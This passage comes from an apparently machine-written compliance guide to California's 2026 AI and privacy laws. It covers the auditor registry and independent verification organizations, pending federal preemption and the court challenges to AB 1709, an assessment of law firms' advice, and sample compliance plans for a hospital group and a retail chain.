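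The auditor's report must cover the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Where appropriate, it must suggest a remedy for each deficiency. It must also disclose what the auditor could not assess, including any gaps in access. The report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least 10 years.

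Licensed accountants have to register too, but they can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. The state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

AB 1405 sets no fine. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry, after written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. The agency can't remove a seller who never registered, so prosecutors would probably have to use the unfair competition law instead. AB 1405 has no penalty for the company that buys the audit.

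### Independent verification organizations: SB 813

By January 1, 2028, the same agency must publish the requirements for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates, but its payment cannot depend on the result of the assessment. It can lose its designation over misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

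The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence.

Older descriptions of the bill give IVOs a larger role. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) calls them "super-auditors", because the June version had them check whether systems went well beyond the legal minimum. On August 24, legislators removed the two sets of state safety standards behind that idea and the new commission that would have written them. GovBuddy's summary still describes the commission.

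An IVO can assess only risk, without checking whether a company complies with state law. If it sells covered AI audits in 2029 or later, it must register under AB 1405 like any other auditor. A registered auditor does not have to become an IVO.

### Which laws require outside review

| Law | Who it covers | Does it require outside review? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots for children | Yes, with first audits due by 2029 or 2032 |
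| Delete Act | Data brokers | Yes, every three years from January 1, 2028 |
| CCPA regulations | Businesses whose data processing needs a risk assessment | No, they can do the assessment themselves |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Yes, every year from January 1, 2028 |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a few companies do. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must disclose more, as Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025) explains. They must publish and follow a framework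 for managing catastrophic risks, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that only buys access to someone else's model has no duties under SB 53.

The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer does not have to hire an auditor. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required annual independent audits.

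Illinois has since added an independent audit requirement to a law modeled largely on SB 53. Its audits check whether developers follow their own published frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer under both laws could buy one audit that covers both frameworks. From 2029, the auditor would need to be on California's registry, because checking compliance with SB 53 is a covered AI audit.

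### Whether passing an audit protects a company

Passing an audit does not protect a company from lawsuits or penalties. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could treat the audit as a sign of care and still find the company negligent. AB 1405 offers no protection.

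An audit report can also help the company's opponents in a legal dispute, because it proves that the company knew about any deficiency listed. A company should therefore not commission an audit unless it has the budget to fix what the auditor finds.

BSA pointed out that SB 813 does not specify who formally "identifies" a standard or how a court should decide whether one applies. It also warned that companies might feel pressure to buy audits defensively, and wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit cannot establish negligence. Legislators did not add that clause. SB 813 rules out liability based solely on failing to follow a standard, so a plaintiff can still cite a missing audit alongside other evidence.

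### The objection to a California-only system

BSA worried about California-only rules and also objected that the state was creating its own class of approved auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit. It preferred that companies carry out their own risk management programs and impact assessments. It also noted, correctly, that the statute does not require applicants to have a minimum level of experience, an accreditation or independently validated methods, although the agency can add such requirements to its criteria. The agency must also align its criteria with existing audit standards "to the extent practicable", which reduces but does not eliminate the risk of a separate California system.

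OpenAI, which BSA lists as a member, endorsed both bills two weeks after BSA's letter. Lehane (2026) wrote for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information. He argued that until Congress does so, California could help set the rules for a national system. He added that the recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to support some bills it had not previously endorsed.

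### First in the nation, or third?

The governor's office said the two laws set "first-in-the-nation standards" for third-party audits, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). WilmerHale, which counts states with independent verification laws rather than audit standards, lists California third, after Connecticut and Virginia.

| State | What the law does | Main dates |
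|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Orders a study of whether to create a framework for IVOs | Report due November 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Sets up a pilot program with up to five IVOs | Starts October 1, 2027; ends March 31, 2031 |
| California | Creates a permanent process for designating IVOs and a registry of auditors | Criteria due January 1, 2028; registry due January 1, 2029 |

California is third, counting every law about IVOs. But Virginia's act, in the General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), only orders a study, so WilmerHale is wrong to say Virginia is "imposing" an auditing framework. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, calls Connecticut the first state to authorize a pilot. California's claim to be first is fair for a permanent system with a registry, but not for audits in general, because Illinois had already required them for some developers. Skadden's *Illinois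 Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to do so.

Connecticut is more specific about the use of audits in court. According to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a company can use its verification as evidence only in private suits over personal injury or property damage, and only for the risks that the verification covered. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. The evidence is inadmissible in state enforcement cases. Connecticut must also study whether to recognize other states' verifiers, so one state's approval may not count in another.

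### Steps for buying an audit

1. **Choose the scope.** Name the AI system, the version, the legal duties and the period. "Is our AI compliant?" is too broad to audit. "Did we corroborate every dismissal that relied primarily on the scheduling software between July and December 2027?" is a question an auditor can answer.
2. **Keep evidence from the first day.** An auditor in 2029 cannot reconstruct settings that nobody saved in 2027. The company should keep dated policies, model versions, test results, system logs, records of human review and proof that it fixed earlier problems. It should limit the personal data in these files, because privacy laws apply to them too.
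3. **Check the auditor's status and independence.** From 2029, the company can look up the registration number and confirm that the auditor lists the relevant law. Until then, it should ask for references, sample reports and the assigned staff's recent employers. It should also ask about other work the firm does for the company. A consultant that designs the controls in 2027 cannot audit them as a registered auditor in 2029, so the company should decide early which firm will do which job.
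4. **Write the missing rules into the contract.** AB 1405's independence rules bind only registered auditors. Any contract signed before the registry opens should therefore include those rules, the required report contents and the 10-year retention period.

The contract should set a fee that does not depend on the audit's result and require the auditor to register by January 1, 2029. If the auditor fails to register or is later removed, the company should be able to end the contract without paying for unfinished work. The final version of AB 1405 lacks the confidentiality rule in earlier drafts, so the contract needs a confidentiality clause. That clause must not stop the auditor's employees from reporting the auditor's violations to the state.

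These terms matter most to large chatbot operators, because most of the work on their first child safety audits will happen in 2028, probably before any auditor has registered.

### Example: a hospital group buys three annual audits

Suppose a hospital group uses clinical tools with a known risk of biased results. In 2027 it pays a consulting firm to design its monitoring procedures under SB 503, and the firm then offers to audit those procedures in 2028. AB 1405 would not yet forbid this, but the firm would be judging its own work and would have to stop auditing them in 2029, so the hospital group hires another auditor for three years.

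The first report finds that nobody regularly monitors three of the 12 tools. The hospital group fixes the problem for two of them and postpones the third. Eight months later, a patient sues over a late diagnosis involving the third tool. The hospital group can point to the audit as evidence that it was careful, but SB 813's clause may not help if the state has not yet identified a standard that applies. The patient's lawyer will probably obtain the report and use it to show that the hospital group had known about the lack of monitoring for eight months.

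In January 2029, the auditor still has not registered, so it is not allowed to begin the second audit. As the contract provides, the hospital group withholds the $90,000 for that year and looks for a registered replacement. The new auditor starts by asking for proof that someone now monitors the third tool.

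## Deciding whether to wait for the courts or Congress

As of early December 2026, three lawsuits challenge AB 1709, the law on addictive features for users under 16, and no federal statute overrides California's 2026 AI and privacy laws. A company can reasonably delay spending on a duty if the work is expensive and has no other use, and if a ruling that covers the company is likely soon. Few of the new duties meet all three conditions. If the law stands, a company that delayed pays the same costs later, and possibly penalties for the months it did not comply.

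### How federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing a preemption clause into a statute. Preemption can also be implied, for example when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. A federal agency can preempt state law too, but only under powers Congress has given it.

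Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, does not cancel state AI laws, because an executive order instructs the federal government and the president alone cannot make law for the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the US attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law breaches the Constitution or a federal statute. The loss of funding puts pressure on state legislators but does not change companies' duties.

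In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal regulation would implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, Broadband Breakfast reports. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, it will only be the agency's interpretation of existing law, and courts can disagree.

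### Where federal action stands

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, so the federal government's legal theory remains untested. Colorado is the best argument for waiting, because companies that had postponed expensive testing avoided paying for requirements that legislators then removed. But the replacement law still requires notices, and California's legislators have shown no similar wish to remove requirements. As of early December, no Justice Department suit against a California AI law was publicly known.

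The main proposal in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors, so most of California's package would survive.

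On November 19, Trahan published a summary that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Broadband Breakfast notes that this leaves open who decides whether a state law is more protective.

The bill will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing, although a federal standard is possible. Any new bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A company should not plan on Congress canceling a duty that starts on January 1.

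### The three suits against AB 1709

On November 4, Google, Meta and TikTok each sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta in federal court. The case numbers and arguments below come from The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026).

| Plaintiff | Federal court in California | Case number | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and YouTube | Northern District | 5:26-cv-13204 | Parents should be able to choose |
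| Meta | Northern District | 3:26-cv-13201 | The law overrides editorial discretion |
| TikTok | Central District | 2:26-cv-12965 | TikTok would have to redesign its service for younger users |

All three argue that the law violates the First Amendment. They also invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post and overrides inconsistent state laws. Lecher (2026) reports in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* that the companies want the courts to block AB 1709 before it takes effect. No ruling had been reported by early December.

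The closest precedent favors the state. In August, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the addictive feed rules in SB 976. The same three companies had argued that their feeds express a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Davila wrote that software predicting what will hold someone's attention is "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. He found it made no difference that employees had designed the software and set its goals.

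EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* says the new suits mostly rehash that case, in which EPIC filed a brief on California's side. But it overlooks that AB 1709, unlike SB 976, does not let parents allow the feed, so Google's emphasis on parents is partly a new argument. The Supreme Court has also not decided when an algorithmic feed counts as expression, and a judge in the Central District does not have to follow Davila.

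Other platforms may gain little even if the plaintiffs win. Each company is challenging the law as it applies to its own services, so a victory for Meta would not automatically protect a small video app. The appeals court explained in 2025 that the companies themselves must take part in these challenges because judges have to examine how each feed works. A trade association could still ask a court to strike down the whole law, but it would have to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the valid ones.

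No suit against any other law in the package had surfaced by early December. New complaints can take time to appear in public indexes, so a company should check the federal dockets before assuming there are none.

### Ranking the laws by legal exposure

"Exposure" here means the risk that a court or Congress will block a significant part of a law, not the chance that someone will sue.

| Exposure | Laws | Main threat |
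|---|---|---|
| Highest | AB 1709 and SB 1119 | Free speech claims; also Section 230 for AB 1709 |
| Moderate | AB 2246, SB 1050, SB 1000, AB 2713 and AB 1609 | Claims that the state compels or restricts speech |
| Low in court, higher in Congress | SB 813, AB 1405 and developers' duties under SB 503 | Federal preemption |
| Lowest | SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331, AB 1883, SB 354 and AB 1798 | Narrow conflicts with federal law |

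**Laws that restrict speech.** AB 1709 ranks high for legal risk because well-funded plaintiffs are already in court, even though the August order weakens their case. SB 1119 ranks high because it limits what chatbots may say to children and requires risk assessments resembling a requirement that courts rejected in the earlier children's design act. California's best reply is that SB 1119 makes operators assess their own product rather than other people's posts. If a court blocked only the limits on conversation, the time limits and crisis protocol could still apply.

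AB 2246 is safer from legal challenge than the act it replaces because it does not require impact assessments, but challengers could attack its vaguer language, such as its reference to contract terms resulting from a "design feature."

**Laws that compel disclosures.** NetChoice is challenging AB 56, a 2025 law that requires mental health warnings on social media. The group argues that the state cannot force platforms to "act as a mouthpiece," according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Advertisers could make the same argument against SB 1050, and chatbot companies could make it against AB 1609. In 2024, Judge Davila also blocked a disclosure requirement in SB 976.

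California can defend the disclosures in its new AI laws more easily than health warnings, because people can dispute whether social media harms a particular child but not whether a performer in a commercial is synthetic. In May, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026) defended Colorado's social media notices as "fact-based". A plain statement that a customer is talking to AI fits that description even better. A court might still object if a disclosure took up so much of a short advertisement that it left too little room for the advertiser's message.

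**Laws on model developers.** SB 813 and AB 1405 concern third-party auditing, which the FRONTIER Act also covers, but they regulate auditors and do not require developers to hire one. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest models, is a clearer target for preemption because it requires safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 503, like Colorado's original act, tries to reduce biased outcomes, so the FTC's theory could apply to it. Its documentation rules for developers might also count as "risk transparency". Hospitals would have less reason to expect relief because the federal bill preserves rules for deployers. Under floor preemption, any of these laws that were stricter than the federal standard would remain in force.

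**Laws on employment and insurance.** States have long regulated dismissals, workplace privacy and insurance. Many federal employment laws set minimum standards that states may exceed, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally leaves insurance regulation to the states unless Congress specifically legislates on it. California's laws in these areas also mostly regulate conduct, not speech.

The best argument for waiting for the courts concerns particular clauses. Federal labor law often prevents states from regulating conduct that it already protects or prohibits. An employer could therefore challenge SB 947's ban on predicting and punishing workers' use of their rights, as it applies to predictions about union activity. Insurers could challenge SB 354's limits on data sales by citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling and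 using doctors' prescribing records for marketing. If either challenge succeeded, the rest of that law would probably remain in force.

**Interstate commerce.** Companies may also argue that California is regulating business in other states, but this is a weak reason to wait. The new laws generally treat local and out-of-state companies alike, and in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were elsewhere. NetChoice made the interstate commerce argument against the earlier children's design act, alongside its free speech claims. The argument is strongest against SB 1000, because a company that runs an image generator cannot easily tell which files will end up in California.

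### What delay could cost

Suppose a video app has 3,000 California users under 16, and complying with AB 1709 would cost it $400,000. Its lawyers estimate a 60% chance that a court will block the law for this company before anyone enforces it, which is generous after the August order. Waiting would save an expected $240,000, but a 40% chance of a $600,000 penalty would cancel out that saving. At the maximum of $50,000 per minor for a knowing violation, penalties for 12 users would reach $600,000, and penalties for all 3,000 would reach $150 million.

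A court might impose a far smaller penalty on a platform that had tried to comply, but a company that deliberately ignored the law would struggle to argue that its violation was merely negligent.

An employer under SB 947 faces smaller penalties but worse odds if it waits. Suppose compliance costs $30,000 and the law has a 5% chance of being struck down or preempted. Waiting saves an expected $1,500. If the employer then dismisses 40 people unlawfully, the expected civil penalty is $19,000, before any punitive damages or attorney's fees.

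A preliminary injunction blocks enforcement only while a case continues, and a higher court can reverse it. Courts have not settled whether a state can then seek penalties for what a company did while the injunction was in force. An injunction against the Attorney General also does not stop a family from suing under SB 1119, although the company could raise the same constitutional argument in its defense.

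Companies also should not expect a pause in enforcement while Congress debates. On November 15, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

### Choosing between full compliance, partial compliance and waiting

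Full compliance makes sense for the employment, insurance and health care laws, which are unlikely to disappear. It also makes sense where the work serves another purpose. For example, a platform that builds a non-personalized feed for AB 1709 will need one for SB 976 anyway, because some parents will refuse consent. Similarly, SB 976 and the Digital Age Assurance Act each require age checks.

For the speech laws, complying with the cheap and reversible parts is usually better than waiting. Adding a caption to a commercial or a notice to a chatbot costs little, and the company can remove it after a favorable ruling. A platform can turn off autoplay and personalized feeds for users under 16 instead of deleting their accounts, because it may not be able to restore deleted data. It can build this control now and activate it on January 1 unless a court order covers its service. Contracts for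 new compliance tools can include a right to cancel if a court blocks the law.

This approach works only if the inexpensive measures satisfy the duty. A chatbot operator that posts a child safety policy but postpones the crisis protocol violates SB 1119 once the protocol becomes mandatory.

Waiting is easiest to justify for duties that start much later. An operator with $500 million in revenue does not need its first SB 1119 audit until 2029, so it can keep the necessary records now and hire an auditor later. A developer can also postpone voluntary audits until Congress settles what auditors must check. For duties that start in January, waiting is defensible mainly if a company has its own court case, or if its exposure is so small and uncertain that compliance would cost more than any realistic penalty.

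A company that waits should work out with its lawyers which ruling it is waiting for and the latest date it can start work and still meet the deadline. If a system takes ten weeks to build and the deadline is July 1, the latest start date is April 22, even if the court hasn't ruled by then.

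## What law firms advised, and how to order the work

Law firms published much of their advice on the 2026 laws before Newsom had acted on the bills. Most of the tasks they recommended are still sensible, but some of the duties they described never became law. A company should therefore check the date of a law firm's alert before using it as a checklist.

### Advice from before the signing deadline

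The earliest alerts are the least reliable on details. Crowell's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) appeared on February 11, nine days after Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 947, when the bill still let workers sue. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) warned of a 90-day notice requirement for layoffs caused by AI, but the final law kept the period at 60 days.

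Fisher Phillips' advice on which software to check has held up better. The firm told employers to list tools that rank job candidates, flag employees for discipline, pick people for layoffs, predict who will resign or set schedules, even if the vendor doesn't market them as AI. SB 947 does not cover job candidates, but the state's existing discrimination and privacy regulations do, so the full list is still useful.

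CDF Labor Law's September 3 alert gave employers the most practical steps: list the tools, have a trained person review their recommendations, prepare notices, make sure each worker's data is easy to find, and review vendor contracts. The alert mentions the civil rights regulations but not the CCPA's rules on automated decisions, which start six months before SB 947 and set a stricter test for human review. It also omits the employer's burden of proof, which is the main reason to keep good records.

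Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* followed a day later and addressed companies in general. It advised them to start evaluating their privacy programs, AI governance, handling of consumer requests, vendor management and product development. It suggested focusing on AI in employment decisions, AI-generated content and sensitive personal information. Newsom later vetoed AB 1542, which would have changed the rules on sensitive information more than any other bill, so many companies can now give that area less attention.

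On September 15, Tobey and colleagues stressed provisions that no other state has, such as the ban on relying solely on software to dismiss workers and the default limits on children's chatbot time. This helps a national company see where a compliance program built for other states will fall short. But it is a poor guide to priorities, because an unusual rule may affect very few companies, as with neural data, which hardly any employer collects.

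Wilson Turner Kosmo's *September 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) listed the four workplace AI bills alongside other employment bills, including one on discrimination over menopause-related conditions. The list is a useful reminder that human resources departments have other new laws to prepare for. But the update described SB 951 as requiring notice of reduced hiring, which the final law does not require.

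### Advice from after the deadline

Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) confirmed that SB 951 leaves the layoff law's thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged. An employer can therefore keep its existing process and change only the notice template and how it records the reasons for a layoff.

On October 5, WilmerHale identified four themes: stricter deletion rules, AI audits, shifting litigation risk, and the state's focus on children's safety and AI transparency. It advised organizations that rely on AI to monitor the audit laws closely because outside assessments may become more important. This reason is a prediction about the market, since SB 1119 is the only one of the 2026 laws that requires companies to buy an audit.

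Technology Law, a blog by Frankfurt Kurnit, added the governor's decisions to its list of bills on October 14 but left the descriptions mostly unchanged. The list is a quick way to check whether a bill became law, but it contains little advice on what to do.

*No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), published on October 27 by the human resources consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, told employers that a reviewer must use information from outside the automated system. The chaptered text that GovBuddy reproduces, however, also lets the reviewer rely on the system's own data. Looking at other evidence is good practice, but an employer does not break SB 947 just because its reviewer relied on the system's data.

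### What the alerts leave out

In their employment alerts, the law firms agree that employers should find out which tools they use and keep a person involved in dismissals, but they differ on how much that person must do. Fisher Phillips expected that employers would have to show that a person made the final decision. Under the final law, a manager who approves a recommendation without checking it has made the final decision but has not corroborated it.

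The general alerts can also omit industry-specific laws. Neither Wiley's alert nor Technology Law's list mentions SB 354, the insurance privacy law. Faegre Drinker's *California SB 354* (2025) and the article by Lawson and colleagues describe only drafts of it. In health care, Tobey and colleagues summarized four bills, but Newsom later vetoed two of them. Insurers and hospitals should therefore ask their lawyers for advice based on the final laws.

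Employers with several sites also need to check local rules, because SB 947 leaves in place any city or county ordinance that protects employees at least as well as it does. This point is missing from CDF Labor Law's alert.

### Separating legal duties from recommendations

Law firms and consultants sell compliance work, so they have a reason to describe laws broadly and recommend more than the minimum. CDF Labor Law's alert lists consulting a lawyer as its last step and ends by inviting employers to contact the firm. VinciWorks ends its summary with a link to its own AI courses. Their advice may still be right, but a company should ask which law requires each task.

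| Task | What the law requires | What advisers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| List AI tools | SB 947 requires no list; SB 503 requires health providers to identify clinical tools with a risk of bias | CDF Labor Law and Fisher Phillips: list every tool that evaluates workers |
| Review discipline and dismissals | SB 947 requires corroboration when the employer relies primarily on software | CDF Labor Law: review any AI-assisted recommendation |
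| Look beyond the system's data | Optional under SB 947 | Employment Practices Solutions: always do so |
| Train reviewers | SB 947 has no training rule; under the CCPA, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output | CDF Labor Law: use a trained reviewer |
| Update vendor contracts | The CCPA and, for insurers, SB 354 require specific terms | CDF Labor Law: cover transparency, data access and compliance support |

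No law requires an employer to list the tools it uses, but this recommended step is worth doing because an employer without that information cannot tell when it owes someone a notice. Most companies can postpone a voluntary audit or a general AI course for all staff.

### Which laws let private people sue

Several laws in the package besides SB 1119 let private people sue, either directly or by extending an older law that allows private claims. WilmerHale is therefore wrong that only SB 1119 does, though it is right that SB 947 does not.

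| Law | Who may have a claim | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| SB 867 | Someone injured by a violation of the toy ban | Liability rules in SB 243 |
| SB 354 | Someone whose insurer refuses access, correction or reasons, or unlawfully discloses information | The insurance privacy act |
| AB 1798 | Someone whose genetic test an insurer misuses | The Insurance Code |
| SB 951 | Employees who do not receive a required layoff notice | Cal/WARN |
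| SB 1111 | A person whose likeness or voice a company copies | Right of publicity |
| SB 1050 | Consumers who lose money because of an advertisement | False advertising and unfair competition laws |
| AB 1979 | Users whose information a health chatbot company negligently releases | Medical confidentiality law |
| AB 2 | Children injured by a social media platform's negligence | Negligence law |

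Most of these claims rest on older laws, but that distinction makes little difference to a company's legal budget.

### Six steps, in order

1. **Inventory.** List each AI tool with its vendor, purpose, users and outputs, and note what happens after each output. Add the personal data it uses and where that data comes from. Start with tools affected by the nearest deadline, because a complete inventory can take months.
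2. **Owners.** Give each law one named owner who has the authority to switch off a tool or delay a launch. This matters most when a law crosses departments. AB 1609 affects the website, the phone system and staffing, so each department could assume that another is handling it.
3. **Contracts.** Settle these before writing notices, since much of the information has to come from vendors. An employer cannot describe the data behind a dismissal if its vendor refuses to reveal it.
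4. **Notices.** Combine them where the law allows. One message at the start of a chat can explain that the customer is talking to AI, that the company records the conversation and that a supplier receives it. SB 947's postuse notice cannot be a paragraph in a dismissal letter, and it does not replace notices about work quotas.
5. **Training.** Teach people the task they will perform. Reviewers should practice on old cases, and marketing staff should learn to recognize when an advertisement needs a disclosure. The CCPA regulations already require companies to train the people who handle privacy requests.
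6. **Records.** Set up storage before a duty begins, with a deletion date for each type of record. The CCPA regulations, for example, require businesses to keep records of privacy requests for at least 24 months.

Some of this work helps a company comply with several laws at once. The same search tool can find a customer's data to delete under SB 923, an employee's data to describe under SB 947, and a policyholder's data to copy under SB 354. The response differs under each law, so the company still needs three templates.

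A check before each software release can also catch an update that resets users' privacy settings, which AB 2561 prohibits, or one that adds emotion scores to a tool for monitoring workers, which AB 1883 restricts. Companies that offer clinical software or children's chatbots can use the same check to decide whether they need new bias tests or a new risk assessment.

The inventory also supplies much of the information for the CCPA's risk assessments. Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws* pointed out in 2025 that both training and using an automated tool to make employment decisions require an assessment. An employer that lets a vendor train such a tool on its staff records should include that training in the inventory.

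### Example: a 2,000-person company plans to July 2028

Suppose a home-improvement chain has 2,000 employees, all in California, and $700 million in annual revenue. It has a customer service chatbot, and its subsidiary is a licensed insurer with 24,000 home and renters policies. Attendance software recommends which store employees to discipline or dismiss, and another program scores call-center agents' tone.

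The chain starts planning on December 7, 2026, 25 days before the first new duties begin. That is too little time for a full inventory, so it deals with the January deadlines first.

| Dates | Main work |
|---|---|
| December 7–11, 2026 | Name an owner for each law; question the vendors of the chatbot and employee software |
| December 14–31, 2026 | Turn off tone scores; add the chatbot notice and a way to reach a human; include purchased data in deletion searches; brief the marketing team |
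| January 4–February 26, 2027 | Complete the inventory |
| March 1–April 8, 2027 | Agree on changes to employee software and vendor contracts |
| April 9–June 30, 2027 | Build data exports; write postuse notices; practice reviews |
| July 1, 2027 | SB 947 begins |
| July–December 2027 | Finish CCPA risk assessments for older systems; map the insurer's data |
| January–March 2028 | Report on the assessments by April 1; renegotiate insurance vendor contracts |
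| April–June 2028 | Test the insurer's notices, access requests and refusal letters |
| July 1, 2028 | SB 354 begins |

The legislature's fiscal analyses mainly estimate a bill's cost to the state, so the chain has to use vendors' quotes and its own staff time to estimate what this plan will cost.

**The chatbot.** AB 1609 deserves attention before SB 947, even though the employment law received more publicity. It starts six months earlier, and the penalty for a first violation can be $5,000 instead of $500. The chain expects customers to ask for a human 600 times in a ten-hour day, or 60 times an hour. At eight minutes per conversation, that would keep eight agents constantly busy, and a queue would form whenever requests came in faster than usual. The chain therefore schedules 11 agents and offers a call at a set time within one business day when the expected wait is more than 15 minutes.

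Store managers currently approve the attendance software's recommendations without opening the employee's file. From January 1, dismissals made this way would fall under the CCPA's rules on automated decisions. To avoid that, the chain assigns two trained reviewers who examine the evidence and can reject a recommendation. The reviewers also get six months of practice before SB 947 takes effect. The chain still needs a risk assessment, which is due by December 31, 2027 because it has used the software since 2024.

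The vendor needs 12 weeks to build a report showing which data affected each employee's score, so the chain must order it by April 8 to have it by July 1. If the vendor is three weeks late, the report will arrive on July 22. Until then, the chain can stop using the scores for discipline and dismissals.

In June, the reviewers re-examine 20 old dismissals as a test. They cannot check three because the vendor deletes attendance logs after 90 days. The chain extends the storage period to four years, which also complies with the civil rights regulations.

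The insurer makes some purchasing decisions well before SB 354 begins to apply. It plans to introduce a new policy system in the fall of 2028. By then, the law will bar new systems that cannot delete individual records, so the insurer makes deletion a requirement when it asks for bids in 2027.

The insurer's three-year contract with a claims company comes up for renewal in March 2028. SB 354 would not require the new contract terms until the next renewal, in March 2031, unless the parties amended the contract sooner. The insurer adds the terms in 2028 anyway because it will need the claims company's help with customers' requests from July.

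The store's chatbot also answers questions about renters insurance. The chain labels those conversations so that the insurer can find them when a policyholder asks for a copy of their information. The store's marketing team wants to use the insurer's customer list to promote smoke alarms, but the insurer must let customers opt out before sharing it.

If the 24,000 policies renew evenly through the year, the insurer will send existing customers about 2,000 privacy notices a month from July 2028 to June 2029. The insurer has a shorter deadline for new customers. Someone who first gives it information on Monday, July 3, 2028, must receive a notice by July 24.
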